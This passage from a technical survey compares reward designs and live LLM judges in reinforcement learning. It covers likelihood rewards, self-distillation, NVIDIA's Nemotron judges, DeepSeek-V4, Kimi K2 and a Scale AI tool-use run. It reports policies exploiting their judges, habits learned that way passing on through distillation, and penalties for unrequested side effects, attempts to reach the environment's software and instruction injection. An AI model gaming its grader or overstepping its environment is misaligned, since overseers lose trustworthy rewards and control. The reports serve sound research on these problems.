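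In GRPO the subtraction cancels out, so only setting negative results to zero can affect the advantages. Yu and colleagues also drop prompts whose rewards hardly vary. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 across seven reasoning benchmarks with RLPR, 52.6 with rule-based checks, 52.0 with a verifier model and 49.4 with VeriFree.

### Long reference answers

Most open-ended tasks need answers much longer than seven tokens. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so VeriFree's reward is practically zero however good the reasoning is. Taking the logarithm avoids this, because the same answer then scores about −71 and small improvements still change the reward noticeably. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses this logarithmic reward, but for final answers that the policy puts in a box.

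*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short and long answers. On mathematics problems with short answers, all of them worked about as well as checking correctness, provided the policy always chose its most probable next token. On proofs and general instructions, VeriFree's reward did not improve the policy's predictions of the reference answers. The logarithmic reward improved them, but only as much as ordinary fine-tuning on those answers.

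The policies trained with the logarithm also almost stopped reasoning. When Llama-3.2-3B learned to write proofs, its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, so the reinforcement learning had in effect become fine-tuning. Measures that kept the reasoning long either made the results worse or left them no better than fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with a related reward eventually beat fine-tuning, but it trained for about ten times as long.

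A long reference is also only one of many good responses. The probability of a reference answer about the acidosis patient depends on its wording and order as well as its medical content. Scoring a response by its word overlap with the reference has a similar weakness. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), such scores miss key content and give noisy rewards.

### What each method needs

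Developers can check before training whether one of these methods suits their task:

| Method | Requirement | Test before training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | A rubric that the model can already act on | Compare scores for responses written with and without the rubric |
| Programs | Criteria that code can check | Find what share of the rubric's weight such criteria carry |
| Reference probability | A trusted answer, preferably short | Look at the length of the answers and how many wordings would be correct |

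For medical advice, self-distillation is usually the only one of the three that fits. It can teach the policy little beyond what the original model could already do when given the rubric, whereas GRPO can reinforce any good response the policy samples.

Developers still need a way to decide when to stop training. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade the policy every 50 steps and choose the best checkpoint. The self-internalization gap requires no judge, but it is a poor measure for choosing a checkpoint. Self-distillation trains the policy to reduce almost the same quantity, so the gap could keep shrinking after the responses had stopped improving.

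## What developers report from large training runs

Most of the controlled experiments used policies with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Technical reports on much larger models show which grading methods developers use and can afford. These reports are weaker evidence of how well a method works, because developers usually change many things at once and rarely publish grading costs or describe failed runs.

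NVIDIA, DeepSeek-AI and Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models) all report using live judges for open-ended tasks. All three trained their judges specifically to grade, whereas most of the experiments used judges without such training.

### How NVIDIA's judge changed

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA built its judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model several times the size of the policy, and trained it with GRPO. The judge reads a conversation and two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two.

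Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 judge calls. NVIDIA instead compared each response with the next one and the last with the first, which takes 16 calls. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which used a judge trained from the same Qwen model, went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. With only two comparisons per response, a mediocre response can score well because its neighbours happen to be poor.

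The policy in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA observed that larger policies exploited the judge more, particularly when the judge was smaller or less capable. Judges that reasoned before scoring reduced the problem but did not solve it, so NVIDIA built a new judge from an early version of Ultra.

NVIDIA gives no figures for this observation. The part about weaker judges fits the controlled experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no clear effect of policy size, but their largest policy was far smaller than Ultra.

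The Ultra judge can also follow principles that the developer supplies. It scores the responses on each principle and then overall, and NVIDIA used only the overall scores as the reward. After each round of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and collected new training data for the weaknesses it found. Developers could change the principles between rounds without retraining the judge.

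For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA made three more changes to the grading of chat responses:

- It trained a new version of the Ultra judge with a penalty for long reasoning. Together with a technique for drafting several tokens at once, this made training substantially faster.
- The judge compared every response with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open Google model, so all responses in a group had the same opponent.
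- The reward was the average of the judge's scores on the individual rubrics, in place of its overall score.

NVIDIA does not say who wrote these rubrics or whether they stayed fixed during training.

| Report | Judge built from | Each response compared with | Comparisons for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Qwen3-235B | Its two neighbours | 16 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Qwen3-235B | All other responses | 120 |
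| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Its two neighbours | 16 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Nemotron 3 Ultra, with shorter reasoning | One fixed response | 16 |

It is hard to tell whether the latest changes improved the policy. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons and the older Ultra won 34.3%. But human votes on Text Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, show no consistent lead for either model. Ultra led by 32 rating points in the unadjusted votes, the two were about level after an adjustment for style, and Super led by 55 points after an adjustment for factual accuracy.

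None of these results isolates the effect of the new judge. Super's Arena ratings were preliminary, and Ultra has more than four times as many parameters as Super. NVIDIA also tracked the effect of its chat training on an internal benchmark, apparently the same one, so the process may have favoured changes that earned better ratings from Gemini.

NVIDIA also used a live judge for questions with known answers. When it trained a model to specialize in reasoning, it had DeepSeek-V4-Flash check the policy's answers to mathematics and science questions. These questions made up 95% of the prompts. Each update used 4,096 responses, so the judge may have had to check about 3,900 of them. NVIDIA used programs to check responses to video questions and object tracking tasks.

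### When the policy is also the judge

DeepSeek-AI trained a separate reward model to make R1 more helpful. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it stopped using reward models that output only a score. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained now also grades responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its answers and its grading together. DeepSeek-AI does not say who writes the rubrics or whether they change during training.

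According to DeepSeek-AI, using one model as both policy and judge makes the scores very robust, because the judge can use the model's full reasoning ability, and requires few human annotations. But its description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge. With a shared model, the judge improves along with the policy and the developer doesn't have to host a second large model, although grading still takes computing time. The judge probably also shares the policy's mistaken beliefs, in which case it would reward confident answers based on them.

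Moonshot had already used a similar method for *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with a trillion parameters. According to an online summary, the model ranked its own responses by comparing them in pairs. It used several kinds of rubric, some written by people, and could adjust how much weight it gave them. Another summary, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), gives creative writing as an example of the tasks graded this way.

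Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on preference data so that it could act as a judge. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge using the policy's responses to tasks with verifiable answers, so the judge regularly received feedback from outside the model. But learning to recognize correct solutions does not necessarily improve its judgment of a short story.

### Grading before training, and a final stage without a judge

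Developers that use live judges also score many responses in advance. To prepare chat examples for fine-tuning Ultra, NVIDIA sampled several responses per turn from GLM-5, another company's model, and used one of its own judges to select the best. For mathematics, NVIDIA used GPT-OSS-120B to check solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro against reference answers. It then fine-tuned a specialist reasoning model on the 545,431 accepted solutions to 95,164 problems.

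NVIDIA also graded responses in advance to choose prompts. Before training a programming specialist, it removed every problem that the model solved in all eight attempts, leaving about 3,500 problems. The removed problems usually give GRPO no training signal, so dropping them avoids needless generation and grading.

After reinforcement learning, the final models learn partly or entirely without a judge. DeepSeek-AI and NVIDIA (for Ultra) each trained more than ten specialist models, then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. The final model writes a response, and the update moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialist for that subject. Rubric-guided self-distillation works the same way, except that the teacher is a copy of the original model that can read the rubric.

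DeepSeek-AI replaced the whole stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with distillation. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA kept a mixed stage, with a live judge for some prompts, and added distillation afterwards. The chat specialist guided about 15,000 responses during distillation, an estimate based on the batch sizes and its share of the prompts. None of these responses needed a judge. The final model can still pick up bad habits that the specialist learned by exploiting its judge.

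DeepSeek-AI and NVIDIA disagree about which tokens to compare in distillation. DeepSeek-AI compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, because using only the token that the model wrote made updates noisy and often made training unstable. NVIDIA reports that comparing many or all tokens did not help, and that it consistently did worse on some tests of agents in preliminary experiments. The models and training setups differed in many ways, so these reports cannot show which method is generally better.

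### Limits on length, side effects and judge calls

The Nano developers adjusted rewards for length and gave concise responses a bonus if their quality was high enough. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* kept both measures to limit growth in response length. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA added a small penalty for long reasoning by the policy, having also penalized long reasoning when training the judge.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a length penalty that applied only to responses scoring no higher than their group's average. In a run that trained the model to follow constraints, these responses began to lose reward past 32,768 tokens, and the penalty reached its maximum of 0.25 at 49,152 tokens. Long responses that scored above the average kept their full reward, so the policy could still learn to work longer when this led to a better result.

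The same work uses much heavier penalties for forbidden actions. In the tool-use run, the reward is normally the share of required criteria that the response meets, minus a deduction for forbidden content. If the model causes a side effect that nobody requested, the formula becomes

reward = 0.25 × share of criteria met − 0.25

A response that meets 80% of the criteria then gets −0.05 instead of 0.8, and one that meets all of them gets zero. An attempt to reach the software behind the training environment or to inject instructions always gets −0.25. These penalties are far heavier than those in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

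Grading a single research report can require many judge calls. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a research agent with several kinds of feedback. A judge checks whether the report covers the points in a rubric prepared for the question, and a separate call grades the style of the whole report. The judge also labels every sentence as material, supporting or non-essential. The reward for this part is the average value of the labels, so padding lowers it.

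The developers check the agent's factual claims separately, and extracting those claims from a report takes several more judge calls. They acknowledge that this much grading can slow training, so they use as few judge calls as possible and choose carefully how finely to divide the claims.

### Scale AI's tool-use run

In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe a much smaller run at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with LoRA on 3,000 tasks that required tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the policy's tool calls and their results and marked each item of a rubric written for the task as passed or failed. The reward was the share of essential items passed.

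More than 85% of attempts did not fully solve the task, so under an all-or-nothing reward many groups would have contained no successes and given GRPO no training signal.

They tested the policy on MCP Atlas, a benchmark for tool use that also grades with rubrics:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric items covered | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.5 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
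| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The trained policy also repeated fewer calls and usually ended its work properly, while the original model often continued until it reached the step limit. The trained policy still failed more than four fifths of the tasks at the stricter threshold.

Dumitru and colleagues attribute the gain to the rubric rewards, but also to the quality of the data and practical measures such as shortening long tool outputs and limiting the number of steps. They did not report a run with another judge or with an all-or-nothing reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the judge. They also do not report the cost of grading. The article promotes Scale AI's training data. Still, the run shows that a small team can use a commercial model as a live judge for tasks with many steps.

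### Timing and response lengths in production runs

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RL in the Wild*, studied training logs from two production models with 235 billion parameters each, trained on 256 and 128 GPUs. They also measured four smaller open-source training tasks. They report that some developers use a strong language model as the judge to avoid the substantial cost of training a reward model.

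Generating responses took more than 80% of the time in the programming task but only 30–40% in some video tasks. The judge's share cannot be determined from these figures because grading is timed together with other computations by the policy and a reference model.

The production logs show how much a judge's workload could vary. In mathematics, the median response had 8,388 tokens and the longest had about 32,000. In tool use, 90% of the outputs had at most 513 tokens, although accumulated tool results could make the inputs very long. A developer who trains on both kinds of task may therefore find the same judge hardware overloaded at one moment and idle at another.

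Responses to the same image question tended to have similar lengths. If this also holds for open-ended tasks, most responses to the same prompt will finish at about the same time, which helps judges that compare them with each other.

Adding GPUs to the training itself did not always help. In the mathematics task, the update took 301 seconds with 32 GPUs but 449 seconds with 128, because the GPUs spent more time exchanging data. A developer with spare GPUs may gain more by assigning them to the judge.

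*RL in the Wild* also provides timings for training on slightly outdated responses, which Lanchantin and colleagues did not report. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 80 steps and varied how far generation could lag behind the current policy:

| Maximum lag (policy versions) | Training time | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 h 14 min | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 33 h 50 min | 84.7% | 32.5% |
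| 16 | 35 h 15 min | 82.6% | 32.7% |

A lag of up to eight model versions shortened training by 35% with no clear loss in accuracy, and a longer lag saved no more time. The same lag could give a slow judge time to finish grading, though this run tested only mathematics.
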